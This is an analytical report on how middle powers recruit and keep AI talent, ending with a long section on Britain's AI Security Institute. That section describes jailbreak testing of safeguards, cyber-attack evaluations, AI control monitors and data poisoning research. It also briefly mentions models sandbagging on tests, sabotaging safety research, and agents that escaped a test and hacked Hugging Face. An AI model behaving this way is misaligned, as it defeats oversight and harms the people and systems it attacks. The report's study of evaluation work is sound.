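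On this measure Korea had about 57,000 AI workers in 2024, up from 27,000 in 2010. But The Korea Times' *Korea sees brain drain of AI talent amid low wage premium* (2025) reports that more AI workers left than arrived in every year of that period except 2020. About 11,000 were working abroad in 2024. Asia Economy's *They Might All Be Lost Abroad* (2025) puts this at 16% of Korea's AI professionals, about six percentage points above the share for other workers. The 16% fits only if the 57,000 excludes those abroad, since 11,000 is 19% of 57,000 but 16% of 68,000.

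The yearly flow abroad is smaller than the headlines suggest. Asia Economy reports that 1.4% of the AI professionals who changed jobs in 2024 moved abroad, compared with 0.8% of other workers. Even if 1.4% of all 57,000 had left, that would be only about 800 people. Korea's AI workforce could therefore double despite losing people nearly every year, because new entrants far outnumbered emigrants. But the published figures do not show how many of those who left were among the best engineers, whose loss would matter much more.

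The bank's economists blame pay, among other things. Korean workers with AI skills earned about 6% more than other workers, compared with roughly 25% in the United States, 18% in Canada and 15% in the UK, France and Australia. These premiums compare workers within one country, and an engineer who moves abroad probably gains much more. Another Bank of Korea team surveyed more than 2,700 scientists and engineers in all fields, at home and abroad, and found that average pay abroad was nearly double that in Korea. Asia Economy's *70% of STEM Workers in Their 20s and 30s Considering Overseas Jobs* reports that 42.9% of those working in Korea were considering a move within three years, though only 5.9% were making concrete plans.

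Money was the main reason respondents gave for considering a move abroad, but higher pay may not be the best remedy. Asked what was most urgent for Korean science, 39.4% chose the research environment and 28.8% chose pay. Going from "average" to "satisfied" on income was associated with a 4.0 percentage point lower probability of intending to move abroad, and better job security with a 5.4 point lower probability. These are correlations in a survey about intentions, so the exact sizes deserve little weight. Still, a training target does nothing to improve pay, job security or the quality of laboratories.

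In 2025 the government began offering a new visa to highly qualified foreign engineers. The bank's data on AI workers end in 2024, too early to show any effect.

### Singapore's 15,000 practitioners

In December 2023, Singapore's government set a target in its *National AI Strategy 2.0* of raising the number of AI practitioners to 15,000, about three times the number at the time. Practitioners are people such as data scientists and machine-learning engineers, who build and run AI systems for employers. The strategy puts leading researchers in a separate category, called creators, which the target does not cover. Somebody who builds fraud detection for a bank would therefore count towards the target, but somebody who discovers a better way to test frontier models would not.

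The target fits Singapore's wider approach. Chatham House, a London think tank, says the country concentrates on AI talent and on specialised uses in finance and urban planning to keep some independence despite limited resources. Singapore's influence on AI safety comes more from the research meetings it hosts.

Singapore's government said from the start that it would both train local people and hire from abroad, which is sensible for a city of about six million but makes the total harder to interpret. Suppose 5,000 of the 15,000 workers were foreigners who stayed for four years on average. Employers would have to recruit 1,250 people a year to keep the number steady, and a year of tighter visa rules or better offers elsewhere would reduce it. A workforce of 15,000 long-term residents would give the same total and be far more secure. The government could tell the two apart because it issues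 the work passes and knows when each one ends.

### What profiles and papers can show

Almost everything known about AI migration comes from professional profiles or conference papers. Profiles include dates, so a researcher can trace the careers of thousands of people, for example from a degree in Delhi to a doctorate in Tübingen and a job in Zurich, without surveying them.

People choose whether to have a LinkedIn profile, and Maham and colleagues could not find 42% of the doctoral students in their sample. Those hoping to work for an American company plausibly have more reason to join than those expecting to stay at a Bavarian institute, which would make departures look more common than they are. The Korean data probably also have the opposite fault, because they cover only people who have worked in Korea. A student who goes straight from a degree in Seoul to a doctorate at Stanford and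 then a job in California is not counted.

Profiles also depend on what people write about themselves, so the number of "AI workers" can rise because more people mention AI skills, even if no more people have them. Profiles do not normally give nationality, so Maham and colleagues used the country of the first degree as a rough substitute. Splitting the data by origin also makes the results less reliable because the groups are small. About 70% of the 14 graduates with Chinese first degrees had left Germany, and about 80% of the 12 with Iranian first degrees had stayed.

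Conference papers are better for identifying the most sought-after researchers, since acceptance at a selective conference is at least some test of quality, but worse for tracking where they go. A paper gives an author's employer on one date, and the databases that collect this information are often out of date. Maham and colleagues found them so unreliable that they looked up the current employers of 3,796 leading researchers worldwide by hand. Frontier developers also leave much of their research unpublished, so a professor who leaves Munich for one of them may disappear from the data just as a retired professor would. The number of researchers at the very top is also tiny, as Canada's elite share showed.

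The OECD, using LinkedIn data for 2019 to 2022, found that more people with AI skills moved to Germany than left it. Maham and colleagues found more than a third of top doctoral graduates working elsewhere. Both findings can be right, because the OECD's group includes every software engineer who lists an AI skill, and a few hundred doctoral graduates hardly affect that total.

### How a country can beat its target and lose its best people

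Chatham House thinks that middle powers waste much of their potential because they fail to keep the talent they attract. Its main example is DeepMind, a British company that Google bought in 2014 for around $500 million. A headcount can miss this kind of loss.

Suppose a country promises to train 1,000 AI specialists in five years and trains 1,100. The numbers are invented, but the overall stay rate of 57% for the hundred doctoral graduates in this example is within the range that Maham and colleagues found in Germany.

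| | Trained | Share who stay | Stay | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Master's graduates | 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 100 |
| Doctoral graduates without an offer from a frontier developer | 80 | 65% | 52 | 28 |
| Doctoral graduates with such an offer | 20 | 25% | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 1,100 | 87% | 957 | 143 |

The ministry has beaten its target by 10%, and 87% of its graduates are still in the country. If 200 foreign engineers with master's degrees arrive over the same period, the country also has a net inflow of 57 people. These figures would all look good in an annual report, even though the country has lost three-quarters of the people whom frontier developers wanted to hire.

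Spending more on the same programme would not help. If the ministry trained another 1,000 master's students, it would reach more than double its target and raise the overall retention rate to 88%, but still only five of the twenty would stay. Raising the stay rate among those twenty from 25% to 50% would keep five more people but raise the national rate by less than half a percentage point.

No national survey could detect a change that small, but it would be easy to see in a list of names. With only twenty people, an official could ask each of them every year where they work. Germany could do the same for its 150 professors.

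## Denmark's tax break and China's Young Thousand Talents: two programmes with a comparison group

If Germany asked its 150 professors every year where they work, it would still not know how many would have been in Germany without the programme. Most governments do not try to find out. RAND's *Evaluation of the Future Leaders Fellowships scheme*, on a British programme for early-career researchers, is fairly typical of official evaluations. The evaluators reviewed the programme's records and interviewed fellows, hosts, managers and unsuccessful applicants to assess whether the scheme had met its targets and was well run. A ministry needs to know this, but it does not show whether the money changed where anyone chose to work. Interviews with recipients have the same weakness as Canada's survey of its chairs.

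Counting people before and after a programme starts has a different fault, because other things change too. Suppose a country opened a talent visa in late 2025 and more AI researchers arrived over the following year. The Hoover Institution notes that in September 2025 the White House put a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, the main American visa for skilled workers, and some of the new arrivals might have come for that reason alone. Counting before and after can also understate a programme's effect. BCG's *Global Mobility Has Slowed, but the Race for AI Talent Has Not* (2026) estimates that cross-border moves fell in 2025 by 12% among AI professionals and by 19% among researchers. A country whose arrivals held steady that year may have had a fairly good programme.

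A comparison group deals with this because its members live through the same events as the people in the programme. If outcomes for the two groups followed the same trend for years and diverged only when the programme began, the gap that opened is an estimate of the programme's effect. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would otherwise have stayed on the same trend. Nobody can check that directly, so much of the work in a good study is showing that it is plausible.

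### Denmark's reduced tax rate

In 1992 Denmark passed a law that let highly paid foreigners pay a flat income tax of about 30% for up to three years, at a time when the ordinary top rate was 68%. It applied to contracts that started after 1 June 1991. To qualify, an employee could not have been a Danish tax resident in the previous three years and had to earn more than a threshold, which was about €103,000 a year in 2009, enough to be in the top 1% of Danish earners.

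Kleven, Landais and colleagues (2013), in *Migration and Wage Effects of Taxing Top Earners*, used tax and payroll records for everyone living in Denmark since 1980, including the dates foreigners arrived and left. They compared foreigners above the tax break's earnings threshold with those who earned between 80% and 99.5% of it, who faced much the same job market and European migration rules but paid ordinary tax.

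Before Denmark introduced its tax break, about 800 foreigners there earned more than the eligibility threshold. By 2005, close to 3,000 did. After allowing for growth in the number of foreigners earning just below the threshold, Kleven and colleagues found that the scheme had multiplied the eligible group by about 2.2. Without it, the group would have numbered roughly 1,400 (3,000 divided by 2.2). So the tax break accounts for about 1,600 of the 2,200 increase, and the other 600 or so would have come anyway, perhaps because the European labour market was opening up.

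This result is credible because the two groups had followed almost the same trend for the eleven years before the law. By 1995 the eligible group had nearly doubled, while the comparison group had hardly grown. Employers could have exaggerated the effect by raising people's pay from just below the threshold to just above it, which would have moved them from the comparison group to the eligible group. That would have left a dip just under the threshold, but Kleven and colleagues found none. The number of foreigners earning 80% to 90% of the threshold followed the same path as the number earning 90% to 99%.

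The usual way to express such a response is an elasticity, here the percentage change in the number of foreigners for each 1% change in the share of their pay that they keep. The scheme raised that share from about 40% to about 70%. The rough calculation is

elasticity = log(2.2) ÷ log(0.7 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 1.4

and the study's main estimates lie between about 1.6 and 2. This is a large response. Kleven and colleagues expect it to be smaller in bigger countries, which already have more highly paid foreigners to begin with.

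Danes who had lived abroad for at least three years could also claim the tax break, and they made up about 10% of participants, but it had no measurable effect on how many came home. Denmark was apparently cutting taxes for people who would have returned anyway, which is discouraging for governments that hope to win back their own emigrants.

Most of the others came from nearby. A quarter were from other Nordic countries, 19% from the UK or Ireland, and about 20% from Germany, France and the Benelux countries, while 10% were from North America. Like some of Germany's Humboldt professors, many were moving from one middle power to another. Kleven and colleagues warn that such schemes could lead governments to undercut each other, and several other European countries already had similar schemes.

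Danes commonly call the law the Researchers' Tax Scheme because foreign researchers can use it whatever they earn. The study excluded researchers because they have no earnings threshold, so there is no group just below one to compare them with. The doubling was therefore measured among highly paid employees in general, with a disproportionate number in finance, sport and entertainment, and is not direct evidence about scientists.

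### When the reduced rate ran out

The average participant stayed about 2.3 years, and only a quarter stayed more than three. Departures bunched at exactly three years, when the reduced rate ended. The scheme cut the share of eligible arrivals who stayed beyond three years by about 15 percentage points, relative to foreigners who did not qualify.

The scheme brought in people who cared less about living in Denmark, many of whom probably planned a short stay, so the lower share of long stayers does not mean that it drove people out. Suppose that 100 people would have come without the scheme and 40 of them would have stayed for more than three years. With the scheme, 220 come and 25% stay that long, which is 55 people. Arrivals have more than doubled, but the number of long stayers has risen by less than 40%, so reporting arrivals would make the scheme look much more successful than reporting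 long stayers. These figures are only a rough guide, because the 25% and the 15-point gap between it and 40% come from slightly different groups.

Employers also took a share of the benefit. Among foreigners who stayed for at least five years, gross pay rose by about 10% when the low rate ended, compared with those who had never qualified for it. Kleven and colleagues conclude that employers had been able to pay less while the tax was low because employees cared about their pay after tax. The scheme probably cost the government little, though. They estimate that a rate of about 35% would have raised the most revenue from such foreigners, which is not far from the rate Denmark charged.

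### Who accepted China's offer

China is not a middle power, but it runs the recruitment scheme that researchers have studied most closely. In 2011, Young Thousand Talents began recruiting scientists and engineers under 40 with research experience abroad. According to Axios' *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says* (2023), it required recruits to work in China full time, unlike the older Thousand Talents Plan, which often let them keep their American posts. According to Ash, Cai and colleagues' *Bootstrapping Science?* (2022), successful applicants received a bonus of 500,000 yuan (about $75,000) and could apply for a research grant of 1 to 3 million yuan. In the rounds they count, 16,190 people applied, the government selected 3,589 and 3,083 took up the post.

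In a 2023 article in *Science*, Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang studied Young Thousand Talents recruits from 2011 to 2013. They compared 73 people who turned the offer down with those who accepted it. Physics World's *Participants of China’s Young Thousand Talents programme see productivity boost* gives the number who accepted as 339, while a Stanford research brief summarising the study, SCCEI's *Evaluating the Success of China’s “Young Thousand Talents” STEM Recruitment Program*, gives 399.

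| Before the move | Accepted | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| Papers a year | 2.39 | 2.93 |
| Held a faculty post abroad | 14% | 89% |
| Research grants a year (2010 dollars) | $4,439 | $30,365 |
| Output compared with young US-based scientists with Chinese surnames | top 15% | top 10% |

Those who accepted and those who declined published at fairly similar rates, but nearly everyone who declined already had a faculty post and a research budget, and few of those who accepted did. HKU Business School (2023), where Wang works, says that most recruits were postdocs or research fellows, and that the offer appealed most to promising researchers without money for their own research programme.

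This comparison is about who came, and it cannot show how many would have returned to China without the scheme. The 86% take-up rate does not settle that either, since people who apply for a job in China are presumably already inclined to go. *Economic Incentives and the Quality of Return Migrant Scholars* (Jia and Fleisher, 2020) comes closer to answering the question, using records of 953 people hired by 24 leading Chinese mathematics departments between 2000 and 2017. After 2011, the share of new staff with a doctorate from a top-50 department abroad nearly tripled, and the increase was largest in the most elite universities.

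But this is a before-and-after result. Jia and Fleisher adjusted for economic growth and other changes, yet China's universities were improving anyway. Of the seven elite departments whose publications they examined, two had hired no Young Thousand Talents recruits by 2016, and the earlier publication records of new staff improved far more in those two than in the other five. The scheme very likely brought people home sooner or in larger numbers, but nobody has a firm figure for how many.

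### Why the recruits published more

To measure the effect on research, Shi, Liu and Wang made a second comparison, matching each recruit with a scientist who had stayed in academia abroad. The two had earned doctorates in the same field, at the same university and at about the same time, and had similar early records of papers and citations. After the move, the recruits published 27% more than their matches, and they also published more in high-impact journals.

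The biggest change was in papers with the recruit as last author, a position that goes to the head of the laboratory in most sciences. Recruits published 2.4 times as many of these as their peers abroad. When Shi and colleagues adjusted for research funding and team size, the ratio fell to 1.4, so funding and staff account for about 70% of the extra papers. The gains were clearest in chemistry and the life sciences, where research depends heavily on equipment and assistants.

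Ash and colleagues found a smaller effect when they compared recruits from the same years with scientists who had Chinese surnames, overseas experience and similar careers. The recruits' output fell for three years after the move, as one would expect while they set up new laboratories, then rose to about 13.5% above the comparison group in years four to six. The fall and the rise roughly cancelled out over the six years. Ash, Cai and colleagues (2024) reached the same result when they updated *Bootstrapping Science?* with a larger set of matching characteristics.

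The comparison groups may explain part of the disagreement. Shi and colleagues compared recruits only with scientists who had stayed abroad, whereas the rival study's pool seems to allow for scientists who had returned to China without the award. The first comparison therefore measures the combined effect of the move and the money, and the second comes closer to measuring the effect of the award alone. Rejected applicants would have made a better comparison group, but neither team had their names. Both studies found that recruits began to run their own teams, which is probably the safest finding about the scheme.

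The newcomers' effect on their colleagues is less clear. Jia and Fleisher found that mathematicians already in the departments produced about 15% less than peers elsewhere who were unaffected by the scheme. Ash and colleagues, who covered all the scheme's fields, found a gain of about 2%.

### How far this carries over to AI safety

Neither scheme was about AI, and computer science made up less than 5% of the Chinese recruits' publications. A short search found no studies since 2024 that test an AI-specific recruitment scheme, or a recent talent visa, against a comparison group. The closest was *Mapping the Institutional Pipeline for Global AI Talent* (Fry and Glennon, 2025), which examines how immigrant graduates get into top AI companies. It tests no national programme, but it finds that internships are a common way in. If so, a government that makes its offer when a student finishes a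 doctorate may be a year or two late.

The Danish result applies poorly to jobs with low salaries, because a tax break raises take-home pay in proportion to salary. Suppose a public institute offers a safety researcher $150,000 and a frontier developer offers $600,000 (both figures are invented). Under tax rates like Denmark's, the researcher would keep about $60,000 of the institute's offer at the ordinary rate and $105,000 at the reduced one. If the developer's offer leaves $360,000 after tax, the tax break narrows the gap from $300,000 to $255,000. Even with the tax break, the institute would have to pay about $514,000 to match the developer's offer.

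The same tax break would be worth $180,000 a year to someone earning $600,000 at a developer's local office, four times what it would be worth at the institute. So a country might well attract highly paid AI staff this way, but mostly to work for the developers.

China competed instead by offering the chance to run a team. That seems more promising, because safety research needs staff and computing power, and a young researcher in a large company may have little say over what to work on. But most of those who accepted were leaving poorly funded posts in other people's laboratories. A safety researcher at a frontier developer, with a good salary and more computing power than any middle power could supply, looks much more like the 73 who declined. The Chinese evidence suggests aiming at doctoral students and postdocs and accepting that most of the best-established researchers will decline.

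An offer that expires after three years is a poor design for a country that wants lasting expertise, unless a permanent post follows it. If recruits to Denmark, who typically stay a little over two years, had the dip in output that Ash and colleagues found, many would leave before their work had recovered from the move. The dip may be shorter in AI, where researchers don't have to set up a chemistry laboratory, and a short stay could be enough if the job is to build a particular set of tests.

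None of these studies measures how much pay people will give up to work on a problem they think is important. Some safety researchers would give up a lot, and Britain's AI Security Institute has had to rely on this when it recruits. The biggest unknown in applying this evidence to safety researchers is how many would accept lower pay, and for how long.

A government could find out more by comparing the people it funds with the applicants who only just missed out. RAND's evaluators interviewed unsuccessful applicants, so they can be reached. But safety programmes are small. If 70% of 40 winners and 50% of 40 near misses were still in the country after five years, the difference of 20 percentage points would be a very good result, but its 95% confidence interval would run from about −1 to 41. The government could not rule out that the programme had done nothing. It could still ask everyone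 who turned the offer down where they went instead. Shi, Liu and Wang needed only 73 refusals to see whom China was failing to attract.

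## Britain's AI Security Institute: specialising in model testing

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has recruited more than 100 technical specialists, though private companies pay more. Some senior staff came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute specialises in evaluation and tests many frontier models before release. Its researchers all work on the risks of advanced AI, whereas Canada's chairs and Germany's professors can study almost anything. The main frontier developers have also agreed to cooperate with AISI. If Britain's spending fails to influence frontier models, it will most likely be because staff leave too soon or developers do not act on the institute's findings.

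### From a taskforce to a directorate

Rishi Sunak's government created a Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit that November. According to the institute's *Careers* page, the aim was to have technical expertise at the heart of government. Henry de Zoete, then the prime minister's AI adviser, led the work of setting it up. In February 2025 the next government renamed it the AI Security Institute. Adam Beaumont, then the institute's director, describes the change in *Our 2025 year in review* (2025) as a move to a clearer and more focused remit.

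AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so a minister answers for it and it has no separate legal status. This gives it a short route to the prime minister's office but no authority over companies. Its parent department may be changing. A September 2026 letter from the chair of a parliamentary committee, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), is addressed to the AI minister at the Cabinet Office and a "Department for Business, Innovation Science and Trade", but the institute's website still names DSIT.

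DSIT (2026) has set aside £240 million for the institute over the four years from April 2026, an average of £60 million a year. That is a lot for a research group in a middle power, but OpenAI has committed several hundred times as much to computing for 2026 alone. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, about a strategist who was leaving AISI, describes the institute's growth from dozens of people to hundreds in two years. DSIT counted just over 100 technical staff in its report for the year to March 2026. If both are right, a large share of the staff work in policy, operations and management.

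### Hiring outside the usual rules

The British civil service must normally hire through open competition, which is slow. In 2024 the institute told the regulator, the Civil Service Commission, that the people it wanted were used to going from application to first day in about a week. The law lets the Commission make exceptions where the civil service needs them. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes giving the institute "class approvals", which let it hire a limited number of people for a defined kind of role without seeking approval for each one. In return, the institute had to put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews and report whom it hired. The Commission later raised the limit and has since offered the same arrangement to other public bodies.

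The institute has become one of the heaviest users of this route. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 33 senior appointments across government between April and October 2025, 15 of them at AISI. Those 15 were temporary appointments of 24 months each, while the other 18 were all secondments (staff lent by another employer). The list covers only people whose pay or grade reaches the level of a civil service director, yet four of the 15 at AISI had the title software engineer or research engineer.

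AISI also takes people on secondment, and in 2025 the British and American governments agreed to exchange staff between their institutes. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. Security checks are more of an obstacle, because some roles need a clearance that usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK. A researcher who arrives from California on a 24-month appointment could finish it before qualifying for the most sensitive work.

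Most technical offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, according to the AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, an advertisement from mid-2026. These salaries combine ordinary civil service pay with a "technical allowance", which at the top level (£73,475) exceeds the base salary (£71,525). The advertised job, studying how to detect hidden behaviour in models, would probably pay between £85,000 and £95,000. The post of director, advertised in *Director AISI* at £100,000 to £162,500, might pay less than some of the institute's researchers earn.

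*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) argues that the institute has recruited very well despite its lower pay. It can instead offer contact with ministers and early access to several companies' models at once, which no single developer can match. Geoffrey Irving led a research team at DeepMind before he became the institute's chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he calls the institute role his favourite job to date.

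This is decent evidence that some excellent researchers will give up money for work they think is important. It doesn't show how many would, because only those who accepted are on record. A list of refusals, like the one in the study of China's Young Thousand Talents, would show whether AISI loses candidates over pay, the length of the appointment or something else.

### How long people stay

The Commission's list gives the name and term of each of the 15 appointees, but not whether anyone left early or accepted an extension. Their terms end between April and October 2027, when it would be easy to check where they are.

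Short terms require a lot of recruitment. If all 100 technical staff were on 24-month terms and left at the end, the institute would have to hire 50 people a year, about one a week, to stay the same size. If half accepted a second term, the average stay would rise to three years and the institute would need to hire about 33 a year. A two-year stay is more useful here than it would be in a chemistry department, since a good engineer can build a set of tests within months and leave it for others to run. But knowledge of how to get the most out of an unfamiliar model is harder to hand over.

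There is more information about the leaders.

| Person | Role | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Founding member | Left the civil service in August 2024 |
| Oliver Ilott | Founding director | Moved in August 2025 to a more senior post at DSIT, from which he oversees the institute |
| Adam Beaumont | Interim director | Came from the intelligence agency GCHQ in autumn 2025 |
| Henry de Zoete | Director | Returned in August 2026, two years after leaving government |
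| Yarin Gal | Research director | Has left the post |
| Geoffrey Irving | Chief scientist | Started in April 2024 and decided in 2026 to return to California |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer | Gave up full-time work at the end of September 2026 and became vice-chair |

UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reported Rajkumar's departure. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported the change from Ilott to Beaumont, and UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported de Zoete's return. The institute has therefore had three directors in its first three years, and in 2026 it lost its chief scientist and its full-time chief technology officer.

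The reasons were mostly personal rather than financial. Irving gave family reasons, and the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) mentions personal circumstances. Instead of rejoining a frontier developer, Irving is starting a non-profit to research alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), and he will keep advising AISI. The usual measure of retention would count him as a loss to Britain, though his research may help everybody.

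There is also some continuity. Nate Burnikell, who led the safety work of the 2023 taskforce, is now the institute's chief strategy officer.

### A test before release, step by step

Testing starts with a voluntary agreement from the developer. The British government has signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, and each includes a commitment to work with the institute. Google DeepMind added a research partnership in late 2025 that covers shared data and joint publications. Such agreements record what both sides intend to do but don't usually bind either side.

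The developer then gives the institute pre-deployment access, so its staff can test the model with questions and tasks before the public can use it. For some research, the institute also sees reasoning traces (the working a model writes out before it answers) from more than one company's models. Outside testers still see less than employees do. Irving says that research requiring full access to a frontier model's internal workings, or very large training runs, goes most smoothly inside a company.

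What the testers measure falls roughly into dangerous abilities, weak safeguards and unwanted behaviour.

Cyberattack skills are the best documented of the dangerous abilities. The institute has 96 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, which range in difficulty from what a technically minded amateur could do to what takes an expert with ten years' experience. It also has "cyber ranges", or simulated computer networks. One of them, The Last Ones, copies a company's network of about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Testers give each model ten attempts and record how far it gets on average.

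Developers train their models to refuse help with, say, biological weapons, and add filters that block dangerous answers. The institute's staff test these safeguards by trying to get round them, as an attacker would. The worst result for the developer is a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that defeats the safeguards on almost any forbidden topic.

Tests for unwanted behaviour are the least mature. The institute has looked at whether models would sabotage safety research they were asked to help with, and whether they deliberately underperform on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. If models sandbag, the institute's other test results may be too low.

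After the test, the institute sends its findings to the developer, to British officials and to allied governments. It also reviews developers' safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to release. The developer then decides whether to repair a weakness, add a safeguard, delay the model or release it unchanged, and the institute has no power to block a release.

The public learns less, although the institute publishes some results for named models. In spring 2026, for example, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of work with more than 30 systems to describe how fast abilities are growing. Detailed descriptions of jailbreaks presumably stay private until the developer has fixed the weaknesses,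 since anybody could use them. This is sensible, but it makes the findings most likely to change a model the hardest for outsiders to check.

### The four-to-seven-month gap

One of the institute's most useful findings concerns open-weight models, which it cannot help to repair. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone can download and run it. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the parameters of their best models.

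The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches each open model with the closed model that performed most like it and counts the months between their release dates. The testers used 70 of the short tasks and gave every model five attempts at each.

| Open model | Test | Closest closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
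| GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |

For open models that came out between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A full attempt at a simulated network also cost less with the open models, at $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro and an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for either Claude model.

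The institute thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its methods to them. On the other hand, its test networks had no active defenders, so success there does not mean that a model could break into a well-run company. The institute is also unsure whether the trend will continue, because two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large jumps in April 2026. In a joint preliminary test, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation or CAISI (2026), found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 performed well below the newest closed models on cyber tasks.

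If the institute finds a hole in a closed model's safeguards and the developer closes it before release, criminals may have to wait only four to seven months for an open model that can give them the same level of help. The open models' safeguards barely hindered the institute when it tested them, and users can remove those safeguards anyway. Repairing a closed model therefore mainly gives defenders more time, which helps only if they use it.

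### Did developers change their models?

Beaumont reports that the institute worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their defences against biological misuse, found dozens of weaknesses, including new universal jailbreaks, and helped to fix critical vulnerabilities. The claim that British testing changed frontier models is probably true, since a company that invites people to attack its safeguards has a strong reason to fix the weaknesses they find.

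But Beaumont was running the institute at the time and listing its achievements for the year. He gives a single total for the two companies, without separating the weaknesses they repaired from any left unrepaired or saying how long repairs took. A developer's own statement of what it changed after a particular report would be better evidence. Members of Parliament have begun to question the companies directly. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) records that on 13 October 2026 they heard from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about how each works with AISI.

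These companies also have their own staff and other outsiders attack their models, and those people might have found the same jailbreaks a few weeks later without the institute. In that case, the institute's contribution is the weeks it saved and the weaknesses that nobody else would have found, and no published figure separates the two.

Irving describes a second change, in AI control, which means guarding against a model that may be working against its operators, for instance by having another system review what it did. When the institute began studying control, no developer had such defences, so its researchers simulated them, with one team defending and another attacking. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors of this kind. Irving avoids saying that the institute caused this, and the companies could well have developed the monitors independently.

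Some of Beaumont's other large numbers describe risks and do not show that any were fixed. The institute and the security company Grey Swan recorded 62,000 weaknesses in AI agents across different sectors. With Anthropic, the institute ran what he calls the largest study so far of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants text in a model's training data to create a hidden flaw. Developers may well have learned from both projects.

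### Informing governments

The evidence that the institute informs governments is much stronger. Irving recalls that in his first days officials asked him to check the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, the safety promises that AI companies made in 2024, so this work concerned developers as well as governments. He also says the British and other governments widely took up the institute's results on Anthropic's Mythos. According to Beaumont, AISI has run exercises with national security officials to prepare them for new AI abilities.

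In the most visible case, on 29 November 2026, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models, which appeared to be speeding up development. They believed, though they stressed their uncertainty, that AI abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also told Burnham that current safety techniques had significant limitations, and that there was no reliable evidence they would be good enough for much more capable systems.

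Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day, and his office published all four pages. According to the transcript in Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, he set out four principles:

- Humans should be able to control AI at every level and intervene when it goes wrong.
- Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the companies.
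- Governments and developers should aim for the greatest benefit and keep powerful models away from bad actors.

Burnham hopes the G20 countries will agree on a compact when Britain chairs the group in 2027. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) attributes the remark that self-improving AI had "come a lot closer in recent months" to the letter, but in the transcript Burnham says this in his own words.

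Burnham changed his public position within a day of hearing from the institute, but it was not the only influence on him. He had already promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, and he told the MPs that people in the AI companies had been asking for intervention. His speech will not make any model safer unless other governments agree and developers comply, and the institute's letter can only help with the first step.

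### Inspect: influence through free software

The institute's clearest example of influence by adoption is Inspect, a software framework for evaluating AI models, which AISI wrote for its own use and then released as open source.

Running a serious evaluation takes a lot of tedious engineering. Testers have to send hundreds of tasks to a model, give it tools such as a web browser or a command line, keep it inside a sealed environment, record every step and score the results. With Inspect, they write the tasks and the scoring rule, and the software handles most of the rest. They can then run the same test on models from different companies, and other teams can repeat it. The institute has added companion tools, including one for cyber tests and ControlArena, which is for experiments on AI control.

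Beaumont says that governments, companies and academics around the world use these tools, though he doesn't name the companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other countries' safety institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States. The institute gave them nothing for adopting it and could not have forced them to, so they presumably chose it because it saved them work.

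The institute's influence through Inspect is also hard to withdraw. A developer can end the institute's access to a model overnight, but nobody can take back the copies of Inspect that evaluators already have. Others could keep developing the code even if Britain closed the institute.

The weakness of a shared tool like Inspect is that an evaluator can use it to run a trivial test, and a developer can run an excellent test and ignore the result. Inspect probably makes tests cheaper and easier to compare, but it is hard to show that this leads to safer models. If AISI had never written it, another framework might also have become popular. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the government to keep funding Inspect until it becomes the industry standard. They think this would give British testing companies an advantage, because their staff would already know the tool and could work with the people who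 improve it.

### What critics say

The most common complaint is that the institute has no legal power to demand a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that it relies on the developers' goodwill, and that only new legislation could change this. Chi Onwurah, who chairs Parliament's science committee, asked the government in September whether voluntary commitments were still enough, two months after OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

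Beaumont responds that developers keep coming back because the institute's tests are rigorous and relevant to real risks. This argument has some merit. A company under a legal duty might hand over only the minimum, and a narrowly drafted law might not cover some of the material the institute now sees, such as reasoning traces from several developers. A British law would also have limited force over American companies, which could in principle delay launches in Britain.

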